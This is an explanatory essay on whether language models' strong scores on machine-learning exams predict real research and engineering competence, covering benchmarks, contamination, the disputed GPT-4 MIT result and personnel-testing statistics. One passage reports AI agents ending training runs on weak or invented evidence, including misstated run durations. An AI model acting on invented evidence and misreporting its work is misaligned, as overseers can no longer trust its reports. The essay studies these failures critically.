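# Whether strong exam performance by language models predicts competence at machine-learning research and engineering

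## What is an exam score, and what is machine-learning work?

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A language model is a machine-learning program that learned from an enormous amount of text to predict what text comes next, and that its developers then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools such as a code editor and a terminal, so that it can act, receive the result and act again. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and standing instructions.

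Language models now do very well on questions about machine learning. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored nearly perfectly in most areas of a machine-learning question set. It doesn't follow that a model with such a score can build, debug, run and judge real experiments.

Whether exam scores predict competence at machine-learning work matters for judging how close AI is to automating its own development, an explicit goal of leading AI companies. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that many forecasts of explosive AI progress assume AI systems will soon do AI research themselves. Exam scores are evidence for that assumption only if they predict how well the systems do such work.

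### An exam question and a work task

A typical exam question is "Training loss falls while validation loss rises. Name the problem and two remedies." Loss measures how wrong a model's predictions are, so lower is better. Engineers train a model on one part of their data and hold back another part, the validation set, to check how the model does on examples it was not trained on. The problem in the question is overfitting, meaning the model fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. *Overfitting*, a page in Google's machine-learning course, compares such a model to an invention that performs well in the lab but is worthless outside it.

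The same course has an exercise almost identical to this question, but with a test set instead of a validation set. Google's answer, printed beside the exercise, is to simplify the model, increase the regularisation (a penalty on complexity), or make sure that the training and test data are statistically alike. A student who has read the page could answer the question in perhaps ten seconds.

For an example of a work task, suppose a team trains a new version of its model every week, and somebody asks why this week's version scores six points lower than last week's. The cause is that a colleague changed the code that prepares the training data, which didn't make anything crash, and told nobody.

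An engineer who sees a six-point drop in score from one model to another does not yet know that anything is wrong. Suppose both models get about 70% of a 200-question test right. If the two scores are independent, the difference between them has a standard error (its typical random variation) of √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 4.6 points, so a six-point drop may well be noise. On a 2,000-question test, the standard error is about 1.4 points, and a six-point drop is very probably real. Even then, the cause may be a change in the test or unlucky random numbers at the start of the training run.

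If the drop remains after those checks, it could have many causes. *Debugging Machine Learning Pipelines* (2020) lists the input data, badly chosen settings and bugs in the code as sources of failure. The engineer has to work out what differed between the two weeks, including anything nobody wrote down, and then decide which difference to test first, since each test may take hours of computing. To test a difference, the engineer retrains the model with it reversed and sees whether the six points come back. After that, somebody has to decide what to do, because the colleague may have had a good reason for the change, such as removing private information from the data.

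Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds openly available models, describes in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) how it trained a language model called SmolLM3. About a trillion tokens (word fragments) into the run, the model was doing worse than a smaller predecessor had at the same stage, although its loss curve looked fine. The team had already tested every change to the design and data, so it suspected the few differences that remained. One was tensor parallelism, which splits a model across several processors. The team trained a small model with and without it, and the version with it did worse. Every processor had started from the same random seed, so the pieces of the model began with correlated weights. The team found and fixed this within a day of noticing the gap, then restarted the run.

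Another bug in the same project more closely resembles the work task. An error in the data-processing code deleted the system message (the standing instructions at the head of a conversation) from every training sample. Test scores looked acceptable, and the team noticed the problem only because the model would not talk like a pirate when told to. Fixing the error did not change the scores, so the team never had a warning like the engineer's six-point drop.

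The diary covers only one company, but *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) reports much the same from interviews with 18 machine-learning engineers at different organisations. Several engineers had seen a few of the same bugs, such as flipped labels and forgotten random seeds, but most bugs were one-offs. Several engineers debugged without any system, and one "just sort of poked around" until the cause turned up. Engineers often relied on memory for how a data pipeline worked. The interviews predate coding agents, which may now do some of the debugging.

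### The parts of the work

Researchers divide machine-learning work in different ways, and a finer division makes it easier to see what an exam leaves out. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, use four stages: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments (in which they include writing and debugging code), running the experiments, and analysing the results. The engineers Shankar studied, who keep models working in live products, also collect data, deploy models and watch for drops in performance.

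| Part of the work | In the work task | In the exam question |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Decide whether the drop is real and worth a day | The examiner chose it |
| Reading | Code changes, logs, old messages | One sentence |
| Designing an experiment | Pick the run that would separate the suspects | Nothing |
| Writing code | Rebuild last week's training data | Nothing |
| Debugging | Trace the drop to one unannounced change | Name a standard fault from its standard symptom |
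| Running and watching a job | Start the retraining, notice trouble, know when to stop | Nothing |
| Interpreting results | Judge whether regaining four points of six settles it | Interpret two curves that the examiner has described |
| Deciding what to do next | Undo, keep or repair the change | List two remedies without choosing |
| Reporting | Give colleagues the cause, the evidence and the remaining doubt | A few words |

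Someone answering the exam question can also assume that there is a problem, that the problem has a name, and that the relevant evidence is on the page. The engineer starts with none of these and has to find the missing information with limited time and computing.

Some tasks in the table, such as watching a training job, sound like clerical work but aren't. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026), agents stopped training runs on weak or invented evidence. Four times, an agent ended a run after claiming it had lasted 13 to 42 times longer than it really had, because the agent mistook total processor time, which is summed across processors, for elapsed time. An agent could answer an exam question about overfitting perfectly and still make this mistake.

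The table also mixes engineering with research. Engineering means making something work to a standard that somebody can state in advance. Research means finding out what nobody yet knows, including deciding what would count as an answer. Writing code, debugging and running jobs are mostly engineering, while choosing questions, designing experiments and interpreting results lean towards research. The work task is engineering with a little research in the middle, where the engineer forms a hypothesis and works out how to test it.

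Kirgis and Kapoor's team argue that the boundary matters for AI. An agent can improve a score by trying many small changes, but it cannot use that method to choose its hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle a question, or recognize that the whole approach has failed. In their two trials, agents running on models from mid-2026 did all the engineering without human help, but the expert judges rejected both resulting papers. Two trials are very few, but they are enough to make it unsafe to treat "competence at machine learning" as a single ability that a model has or lacks.

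### Four kinds of evaluation

An exam benchmark is a set of short questions with known answers, like those in courses and textbooks. MMLU, one of the best known, has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, drawn from test-preparation material and university courses, according to *LLMs4All* (2025). *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) likens these tests to closed-book exams because the model can use only what it learned in training. They are inexpensive to run and easy to mark, which helps explain why they are so common. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching against a stored answer, while fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

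In a scored task benchmark, the agent gets a practical task with code and a computer, and a program scores the result against a fixed metric. RE-Bench has seven research-engineering problems. MLE-Bench has 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website for data-science contests. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes SilentTrain Bench, the benchmark most similar to the work task. Each of its tasks is a complete code repository with one training bug that raises no error, such as a pass through the data that finishes without processing any of it. The agent must reproduce the bug, fix it and run a command that demonstrates the fix. A hidden test then checks the repair, and an automated judge reviews the written answer and the logs, so a good explanation without a working repair fails. These tasks are far closer to the job than any exam question, but they are easier in one respect, because every repository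 is certain to contain a bug, whereas the six-point drop the engineer is investigating may be only noise.

In an open-ended evaluation, the agent decides what would answer a research question, and experts judge the outcome. Kirgis and Kapoor's team gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and further computing for experiments. The paper's own authors then graded the result as they would a conference submission. *Into the Unknown* (2026) is something of a hybrid, because scientists set the conditions for success on its 15 open problems beforehand, but an agent does the grading.

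A workplace evaluation measures how AI changes the real work of researchers or engineers. Chan and Padarath's team proposes methods including controlled comparisons of people working with and without AI, staff surveys, and software that records how researchers spend their time. They want such data because benchmarks miss much of what makes the work hard, including ambiguous goals, long projects, coordination between projects and messy feedback.

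Evaluations that more closely resemble the job generally cost more and cover fewer cases. Exams are appealing because, if a cheap set of questions could predict the result of an expensive trial, much of that expense would be unnecessary.

### What "predict" means

Psychologists who study tests of people use the word "construct" for the ability that a test is meant to measure. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so capabilities have to be inferred from performance (del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler, 2025, *Self-building benchmarks*). The construct behind the overfitting question might be "knowledge of machine learning". "Skill at finding out why a model got worse" is a different construct, and somebody has to show that a test of one also measures the other.

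A criterion is the real-world outcome that a test score is meant to predict. Here it could be the share of unexplained score drops that a model traces to the right cause. Predictive validity is how well the test score predicts the criterion.

The usual measure of it is the correlation coefficient, *r*. For a group of models with exam scores *x* and criterion scores *y*,

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

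where the barred letters are averages. The top line grows when models that are above average on the exam are also above average at the job, and the bottom line rescales the result to lie between −1 and 1. A value of 1 means that the points fall exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means that there is no straight-line relation. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with the other, so a respectable-sounding correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9%.

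Exam scores can correlate perfectly with performance on work tasks even when every model does the work badly. Suppose five models score 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 on an exam and solve 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of a hundred work tasks, respectively. The correlation is exactly 1, but the model with the perfect exam score fails 95 of the tasks.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"Strong exam performance predicts competence" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for another.

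One claim is that a high score shows competence. This concerns the level of ability, and the five invented models are a counterexample despite their perfect correlation. Supporting the claim requires setting a standard for the job and showing that models above a certain exam score usually meet that standard. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) warns of an "illusion of competence" when a benchmark leaves out parts of the ability that its users care about. In three rows of the table above, the exam question tests nothing.

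A weaker claim is that a model with a higher exam score is more competent at machine-learning work than one with a lower score. Correlation is the right kind of evidence for this claim, because it concerns only how the models rank. The claim is enough for choosing between two models, but since it can be true even if every model is bad at the job, it isn't enough for deciding whether either model should manage a training run unsupervised.

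Even if a high score shows competence, a low score may not show incompetence, because a test that only competent models pass can still fail some competent ones. A low score shows incompetence only if the exam measures something the job requires. The overfitting question plausibly does, since a model that cannot recognise overfitting will probably struggle to explain a drop in scores. But models also lose marks for reasons that have little to do with what the exam is meant to measure. Bean and Kearns's team found that 21.1% of benchmarks require answers in a structured format, which can be difficult in itself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that a model failed one test as written because it had found a better solution for the user than the test's designers had allowed for.

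## How well do language models do on machine-learning exams?

In 2021 GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, correctly answered 7% of a sample of questions from MIT's introductory machine-learning course. In January 2025 o1, a later OpenAI model, got about 90% on the machine-learning part of MMLU. The exams differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but language models went from very poor to very good at this kind of question within a few years. However, some of the most impressive scores in between depended heavily on how researchers set or marked the exam.

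### Early results

The 7% is the baseline that *Solving Machine Learning Problems* (Tran, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) compares its own system with. That system scored 96% on the course's open-response questions and 97% on its multiple-choice questions, while MIT students averaged 93%. It used a neural network to turn each question into a formula, which a program then evaluated, so it was not a language model of the kind people use now. A typical question was to find the length of the vector [10, 10, 1]. Tran and colleagues left out every question with an image and every coding question, although the course's homework is mostly coding.

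The test was also much easier than it sounds. The researchers had 140 question texts, many of them paraphrases of one another, and put 100 different sets of numbers into each to make 14,000 questions. They randomly chose 80% of these for training and tested on the rest, so the training data held, on average, 80 versions of each test question that differed only in their numbers. Accuracy was 96% with 100 sets of numbers per text, 33% with 25, and 2% with three. Some of that drop may be due to having less training data, but a student who understood how to find the length of a vector would not need dozens of worked versions of the same question.

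A group that included some of the same researchers later wrote that this approach had overfitted and did not extend to other kinds of question or other courses. In *From Human Days to Machine Seconds*, that group (Drori, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) collected 646 question parts from twelve machine-learning final exams at MIT, Harvard and Cornell, and gave them to general-purpose language models, including GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

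Drori and colleagues used a much stronger design. Three of the MIT finals went online only after the models' training, so the models could not have learned the answers from them. The teaching staff who had marked the students' papers also marked the models' answers, under the same instructions. On the parts without images, the models averaged 63.3 out of 100 and the students 70.8. Drori and colleagues call this human-level performance, which is a little generous, although the gap was only about two points on two of the three exams. The models' prompts (the text that a user gives a model) could include similar questions from earlier finals with worked answers, which is called few-shot prompting. This seems fair, since students also revise from past papers. However, the comparison leaves out questions with images, which the models could not attempt and which carried about 30% of the marks across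 the finals.

### The perfect score at MIT

*Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* (Zhang, Florin and colleagues, 2023) reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 correctly answered every question in a random test set of 288 questions without images, a claim that spread across social media in June 2023. The test set was drawn from 4,550 question parts in the courses that MIT requires for degrees in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science. The introductory machine-learning course supplied 619 of the 4,550, more than any other course.

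Three MIT undergraduates, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, published a critique of the paper. Most of the faults they found could occur in any exam given to a language model.

GPT-4 reached the perfect score in several stages. It first answered each question without examples, then marked its own answer against the official solution. If the answer did not get full marks, GPT-4 tried again with the three most similar questions in the dataset, and their solutions, in the prompt. If that failed, it tried again with an instruction to reason step by step, and then with an instruction to criticise and improve its answer. Zhang and colleagues describe passing the remaining questions through these stages "until achieving a perfect score".

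An examinee who can keep trying until the marker approves will do well without knowing much. The marking code appears in 新智元's *GPT-4拿MIT满分遭质疑!爆火论文数据集漏洞百出,马库斯、LeCun震惊* (2023), a Chinese news report on the critique. For each question the code had GPT-4 answer in the role of three different experts, with up to five attempts for each expert, or 15 in all. Someone who guesses blindly and independently on a question with four options will hit the right one at least once in 15 attempts with probability

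$$1 - \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^{15} \approx 0.987.$$

The procedure would give a test-taker who knew nothing almost 99% on the multiple-choice questions, which made up 16% of the test set.

The worked examples were another problem. The test set contained 14 duplicates, and the "similar" question in the prompt was sometimes the exact question GPT-4 had to answer, along with its solution. Chowdhuri and colleagues compare this to giving a student the answers just before the test.

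GPT-4's marking of its own work was also doubtful, since a model that misunderstands a topic when answering may misunderstand it again when marking. *Classroom Final Exam* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later measured how lenient an AI marker can be, even when it marks a different model. Experts marked one model's answers to 305 questions, and an AI marker then compared each full answer with the full reference solution. On average, it passed about 20 answers that the experts had failed and failed 11 that they had passed, which raised the model's score by about three percentage points. When it compared only the final values, it wrongly passed about one answer.

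The most telling fault was that at least ten of the 288 questions could not be answered from the information given, and at least one item contained no question. No legitimate score could have exceeded about 96%, so the perfect score was evidence that something had gone wrong. Including a few deliberately unanswerable questions in other exams might help detect similar problems.

Chowdhuri and colleagues also reran GPT-4 without examples or retries. They and volunteer experts marked the first 96 answers by hand and found about 58% right and 32% wrong, with the rest invalid or mostly right. These marks are preliminary, but they are far below 100%. Three MIT professors among the paper's co-authors then objected in a statement that the paper had gone online without the consent of many co-authors. The statement, quoted by the technology news site Wccftech (2023), ended, "And no, GPT-4 cannot get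 an MIT degree." The critique showed that this study gave no good reason to think GPT-4 would ace MIT's exams, but it did not show that GPT-4 would have failed them.

### Harder exams

*HardML* (Pricope, 2025) reports that leading models had nearly saturated the machine-learning part of MMLU's test set, which has 112 multiple-choice questions, by January 2025. A test is saturated when the best models all score near the top, so it no longer separates them.

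With 112 questions, scores saturate well before 100%. By the same calculation as for the engineer's six-point drop, the difference between two models that each score around 90% has a standard error of about four points. A gap would have to be about eight points to be clearly more than noise, and a model at 90% has only ten points left to gain. The answer key also has mistakes. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* cites an error rate of 6.5% for MMLU as a whole. If the machine-learning part is typical, about seven of its 112 stored answers are wrong, and a model that answered every question correctly would score around 94%. Saturation also makes it harder to detect any correlation between exam scores and practical skill.

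Pricope, a machine-learning engineer, wrote HardML as a replacement. It has 100 multiple-choice questions, and any number of the options may be correct, which reduces the chance of a lucky guess from one in four to as little as one in fifteen. The questions began as practice material for job interviews at large technology companies. One is about how a measure of hardware efficiency changes under a memory-saving technique that repeats some of the calculations, and the answer is that it could go up or down. The best model, o1, got 70%, and most of the others got about 65%. With 100 questions, a gap of five points could easily be chance, and Pricope warns against reading much into the ranking.

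Senior machine-learning engineers averaged about 69% on HardML, almost the same as o1. The comparison is rough because the engineers were friends of Pricope, who created the benchmark, and took short quizzes of seven or eight questions. Pricope also asked the models to explain their answers and found that some correct ones rested on bad reasoning. GPT-4o, for example, sometimes picked a number because it looked about the right size. A correct answer reached this way still gets full marks on a multiple-choice exam, but the same method would be an unreliable way for an engineer to estimate how much memory a training run needs.

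The machine-learning exam in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation*, on which Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly perfect in most areas, is far larger, with 970 questions from 53 chapters of three textbooks. Gemini 3.1 Pro created each question by building a chain of solution steps from a chapter, then writing a question that the chain would answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 checked the questions. Checking each step is easier than solving the problem from scratch, which helps keep the answer key reliable. An expert who reviewed 100 of the questions found three wrong answers in the key. The research team kept only hard questions because the easy and medium ones in early trials barely separated the models. The whole set took about four days and $284 to generate.

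An exam that covers many areas of machine learning can show differences that an average would hide. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did about equally well on recommender systems, but their scores differed on online and sequential learning, a theory-heavy area about making decisions as data arrives. A smaller open model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, did well in most areas but came last among the open models in online and sequential learning.

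There are two reasons to be careful with Gemini's result. Gemini was tested on questions it had written, and a model may do better on its own questions than on others. The paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. Its measure of difficulty is the best model's error rate, which is 28% for the machine-learning set. A model that was nearly perfect in most areas would miss 28% of the questions only if it did very badly in the rest. Until someone explains this discrepancy, it seems safer to assume the best model gets roughly 72% of these questions right.

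By the same measure, the best of the 12 models missed 20% of the 85 machine-learning questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. It missed 16 of the 21 machine-learning questions (76%) in Humanity's Last Exam, which experts wrote to be extremely difficult. With so few questions, lucky or unlucky guesses on two of them would change the score by almost ten points.

Among recent exams, language models do worst on CFE-Bench, which Gao and colleagues built from 449 problems in more than 20 scientific and technical subjects. University instructors had set these problems repeatedly in their courses. In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score, 59.7%, with 64.9% on text problems and 48.6% on problems with images. An answer counts as correct only if every value the problem asks for is right. When Gao and colleagues gave partial credit, Gemini's overall score rose to 66%.

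The exam was hard partly by design, since reviewers removed problems that looked too simple and the researchers limited how long the models could reason. Models have improved quickly since February, so today's best may score higher than 60%. The exam also has little to do with machine learning, since 211 of its 305 text problems are physics or mathematics and only 12 are computer science. The results still show how models fail. The models could often complete a single step when it was asked separately, but in long solutions they made mistakes in intermediate results and carried them forward. Giving them one correct intermediate answer helped nearly as much as giving them a long series of sub-questions leading towards the solution.

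### How the format changes the score

The same model can look excellent or mediocre depending on the type of coursework. In *The Lazy Student's Dream*, Puthumanaillam, Bretl and Ornik (2025) had the free version of ChatGPT take a whole undergraduate course in aerospace control systems in autumn 2024. They gave it the questions with relevant lecture notes and submitted its answers. The course is not about machine learning, but it has a similar mixture of mathematics, Python programming and written projects.

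| Part of the course | ChatGPT | Class average |
|---|---|---|
| Homework | 90.4% | 91.4% |
| Exams | 89.7% | 84.8% |
| Projects | 64.3% | 81.0% |
| Whole course | 82.2% | 85.0% |

On the final exam, ChatGPT scored 97.4% on the computer-marked part and 86.5% on the written part. This gap may not be due to format alone, because the computer-marked part reused homework problems with new numbers, while the written part mostly adapted problems from the midterm exams. ChatGPT also had several attempts, but retries seem to have mattered little. In a version of the test without lecture notes, they raised the computer-marked score only from 94.8% to 96.2%.

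Students scored about four points lower on projects than on exams, while ChatGPT scored 25 points lower, so its drop can't be explained just by the projects being harder for everybody. It beat the average student on the exams but fell far behind on the projects, so the exam results would have been a wrong guide to who would do better on the projects. Its project code usually had the basic functions right but failed at fitting the parts together and handling errors. Its reports described methods well but justified design choices badly. One course and one model from 2024 can't establish a general rule, and a current model would surely do better on the projects.

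Zhang and colleagues' MIT data has a similar pattern, though it got much less attention than the paper's perfect score. The older GPT-3.5, with no worked examples in its prompt, solved 73% of the short exercises, 37% of the final-exam parts, 26% of the lab parts and 10% of the project parts. The exact percentages are not very reliable, because there were only 37 project parts and GPT-4 graded the answers.

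Scores can also fall when the format stays the same but the questions require more than recall. In *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?*, Ul Haq and Cabot (2026) gave 60 models 1,171 questions from sample exams for professional software testers. The best result was 112 out of 114 (98%) on questions that ask candidates to recall a term, and 110 out of 135 (81%) on questions that ask them to analyse a situation. The pass mark is 65%, and two models passed all 30 exams. They left out the two most demanding levels, at which candidates evaluate options and develop new solutions, because those questions require essays.

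### Contamination

Much of the text used to train language models comes from the web, where many exam questions are posted with their answers. Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. It can be hard to tell from scores whether an exam is contaminated or saturated, because every good model may score near the top in either case. A saturated exam needs harder questions, while a contaminated one needs new questions, which may be no harder than the old ones.

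The most direct check for whether a model has already seen an exam question is to hide one wrong option in a multiple-choice question and ask the model for the missing text. The rest of the question doesn't determine the exact wording of a wrong option, so a model that supplies it has probably seen the question before. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation* cites earlier work in which GPT-4 did this for 57% of the MMLU questions it was given. In the paper's own trial, three leading models from early 2026 succeeded much more often on the machine-learning part of MMLU-Pro than on the new textbook questions. They sometimes succeeded on the new questions too, perhaps because the options followed a pattern, so a tester has to subtract that background rate. The method can detect exposure, but it can't measure how much the exposure raised a model's score.

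Exams written after a model was trained are a better test of its ability, because the model is less likely to have seen the questions. According to *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces if they dated from before 5 September 2021, but solved none from after 12 September. Easy problems are unlikely to have become much harder within a week, so memorisation is by far the best explanation. GPT-4 could also produce a link to the right contest when given only a problem's title, although it had no internet access.

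A low score on a new exam isn't enough to show that a model had memorised the answers to older ones. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies' claims, describes a test in which researchers gave the 2025 US Mathematical Olympiad to six leading models within hours of the contest. None scored above 5%, though models are far better at mathematics now. The models may have memorised the answers to older competitions, or they may have been bad at writing full proofs, which the Olympiad requires. To tell which, researchers would have needed to mark the same models' proofs for an older Olympiad of similar difficulty.

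Researchers can make that sort of comparison without waiting for new exams by writing a private set of questions that matches a public one in difficulty and measuring how much worse models do on it. One team did this for GSM8K, a public collection of school arithmetic problems, and *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation* reports that accuracy fell by up to 13% for some families of models. An overstatement of that size matters a lot to anyone choosing between two models, but it is much smaller than the collapse on Codeforces.

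Keeping test questions secret also prevents outsiders from checking them. Zhang and colleagues planned to keep their full MIT dataset private to protect it from contamination, but Chowdhuri and colleagues found the unanswerable questions because they could inspect the test set.

Rewording the questions is the easiest test for memorisation to run, but its results are the hardest to interpret. Ul Haq and Cabot's version replaces words with synonyms and reorders the options, which keeps the question's meaning but stops it matching any text the model may have memorised. A lower score may mean that the model was relying on memory, or just that it is sensitive to wording or option order. For instance, a model slightly biased towards option A can lose marks when the right answer moves from A to C, even if the question was never in its training data.

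To separate the two, a tester can reword new questions as well as public ones. Suppose a model scores 92% on public questions and 84% after rewording, a drop of eight points. The tester then writes new questions of similar difficulty, which cannot have been in the training data, and the model scores 85% on those and 79% after the same kind of rewording. That drop of six points can only be sensitivity to wording. If the sensitivity is about the same in both sets, memory of the exact wording accounts for the remaining two points:

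$$\text{effect of memorised wording} \approx (92 - 84) - (85 - 79) = 2.$$

These figures are invented, but without the second pair a tester would have attributed all eight points to memorisation. A stronger test is to change a question so that its correct answer changes. If the model still gives the old answer, it is very probably repeating a memorised one.

A score that stays the same after rewording does not rule out contamination, either. Tran's system handled new numbers easily after training on 80 near-copies of each question, and a language model trained on many phrasings of a question may handle another just as easily. In the same example, the score was still higher on the reworded public questions (84%) than on the reworded new ones (79%). If the two sets are equally difficult, some of that gap may come from contamination that the rewording did not remove.

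## Why do exams predict job performance in people, and does the reason hold for models?

Tests predict how well people do a job, though less well than psychologists used to think. Researchers have studied this since the early 1900s, usually by correlating employees' test scores with their supervisors' ratings. Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, summarised 85 years of this research. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, compared the 1998 figures with revised ones they had published in 2022, most of which are lower.

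| What the employer measures | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| General mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Years of education | 0.10 | none given |

A work sample is a hands-on task from the job, such as repairing a series of faulty electric motors. General mental ability is roughly what an intelligence test measures. A job-knowledge test measures knowledge of a particular job, so it is the closest human counterpart to a machine-learning exam.

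A correlation of 0.40 is useful to an employer, but it accounts for only 16% of the variation in performance. It is also an average over very different workplaces, and Sackett and colleagues estimate that the correlation for job-knowledge tests is below 0.23 in about one setting in ten.

Neither list includes a figure for grades. The closest measure is years of education, which reflects how long people studied rather than how well, and applicants for the same job often differ by only a few years.

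In the revised figures, job-knowledge tests predict job performance slightly better than work samples do. The two estimates come from different sets of studies, but they suggest that, for people, a written test about a job can predict performance about as well as a hands-on trial.

### Range restriction

An employer who hires by test score sees only how the high scorers perform. Their scores are close together, so the correlation between score and performance is lower than it would be among all applicants, an effect psychologists call range restriction.

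Let *r* be the correlation among all applicants, and let *u* be the spread (standard deviation) of scores among the people hired, divided by the spread among all applicants. Among all applicants, scores account for a share *r*² of the variation in performance, and everything else accounts for 1 − *r*². Hiring only high scorers multiplies the part that goes with scores by *u*² and leaves the rest alone. The correlation among the people hired is therefore

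$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}.$$

This assumes that the employer selects on the test alone, that performance rises in a straight line with scores, and that the spread of performance around that line is the same at every score.

Suppose the correlation among applicants is 0.7. Scores have a spread of 10 points among applicants and 3 points among the people hired, so *u* is 0.3. Then

$$r' = \frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{\sqrt{1 - 0.49 + 0.49 \times 0.09}} \approx 0.28.$$

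The share of variation that goes with scores drops from 49% to 8%, although the test is exactly as good as before.

Psychologists can run the formula backwards to estimate the correlation among all applicants, but the older estimates did this incorrectly. In some studies, the employer tests applicants and later measures the performance of those it hired, so the range of scores may be very restricted. In about 80% of studies, researchers instead test people who already work for the employer. These people were usually hired on other grounds, so their scores are spread almost as widely as applicants' scores. Only the studies of applicants show how much hiring narrowed the range, so psychologists took the correction from them and applied it to every study, including the majority that needed little correction.

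Suppose a hypothetical study finds a correlation of 0.30 among current staff. If the true *u* is 0.95, the corrected correlation is 0.31, but a psychologist who borrows a *u* of 0.67 from studies of applicants would get 0.42. Sackett and colleagues made no correction where they had no sound basis for one, which is a large part of why the estimate for mental ability fell.

Critics reply that range restriction can also be serious among current staff. Sackett's team agrees, but only for cases where the employer hired a small fraction of applicants and chose them by something very similar to the test, which they think is rare. Over-correction can't explain every drop in the table. Schmidt and Hunter couldn't correct the work-sample and job-knowledge figures for range restriction, so those probably fell because of newer data. The figure for mental ability may still be too high, since *A Contemporary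 Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) puts it at 0.22 in studies from this century.

Range restriction is a serious problem when comparing leading language models, which often score within a few points of one another on an exam. An exam that correlates weakly with performance among them may still separate good models from bad ones. But somebody choosing between today's three best models needs to know how well the exam predicts performance among those three, and a correlation corrected to cover all models would be misleading.

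### From the exam to the job

Schmidt and Hunter attribute the link between mental ability and job performance mostly to job knowledge. More able people learn more about the job, and learn it faster, and this knowledge makes them better at it. In non-supervisory jobs, the direct effect of ability on performance is only about a fifth as large as its effect through job knowledge.

So a manager who hires an engineer for scoring 95% on a machine-learning exam is being fairly reasonable. But the manager is also relying on several assumptions:

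1. The engineer had not seen the questions.
2. The engineer gained the knowledge through practice that also trained other skills.
3. Nobody can memorise very much, so somebody who knows a lot of the subject probably understands it.
4. The engineer has the ordinary abilities that the exam didn't test.

All four are usually safe for people, if not always. Students do sometimes cram and then forget everything.

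Contamination can break the assumption about unseen questions, as it did with GPT-4 and Codeforces. Writing new questions helps, but perhaps only partly. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* that bar-exam questions resemble each other more than they resemble a lawyer's real tasks. A model trained on many old bar exams could therefore do well on a new one without becoming much more useful to a lawyer. Multiple-choice scores can also mislead for reasons unrelated to contamination. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) found little evidence of contamination but concluded that standard scores were not a reliable guide to medical competence. They blame guessing strategies and biases towards particular answers.

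The assumption about practice is weaker for models than for people. An engineer who can explain overfitting has probably trained a few models that overfitted, and learned in the process to read logs and question good results. A language model could have learned the same explanation from web pages alone. Developers now also train models to write and run code, so many models have had a lot of practice of a sort. But their exam scores don't measure how much, because the models could have learned the answers from text alone.

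People and models differ most in memory. A person would find it extremely hard to memorise enough to pass the 970-question exam from three textbooks without understanding most of it. A model can store far more, so broad knowledge is weaker evidence that it understands the subject. Examiners also design questions around human limits. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that students take without a calculator. The examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles arithmetic with large numbers, which language models have often got wrong. An agent can now use a program for that arithmetic.

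Examiners leave out ordinary abilities because they can take them for granted in people. No machine-learning exam tests whether a candidate can tell how long a job has been running, yet agents in the neuroscience study got this wrong. This seems to me the most serious difference, because nobody has a complete list of what people can do and a given model can't. A longer exam would cover only the gaps its writers had thought of.

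### Can a test predict a job it doesn't resemble?

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that professional exams reveal very little about how a model would handle a professional's real problems. They add that these exams overemphasize subject knowledge, which language models are good at. In the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter accept that a good bar-exam score predicts a competent lawyer, but argue that for AI the exam "measures only performance on the test itself". A model might pass without understanding law or being able to advise a nervous client.

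Some of the sceptics' evidence is old. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a business-school question that the model behind ChatGPT got wrong when small details changed. A reader replied that GPT-4 had got the same question right every time.

More importantly, Riemer and Peter's conclusion doesn't follow. A test can predict performance on a job without resembling the job, and without the test-taker understanding anything. If more computing power and better training data make models better at both exams and debugging, exam scores will predict debugging performance even if the two have no skill in common. Intelligence tests look nothing like most jobs, but they still predict job performance to some extent.

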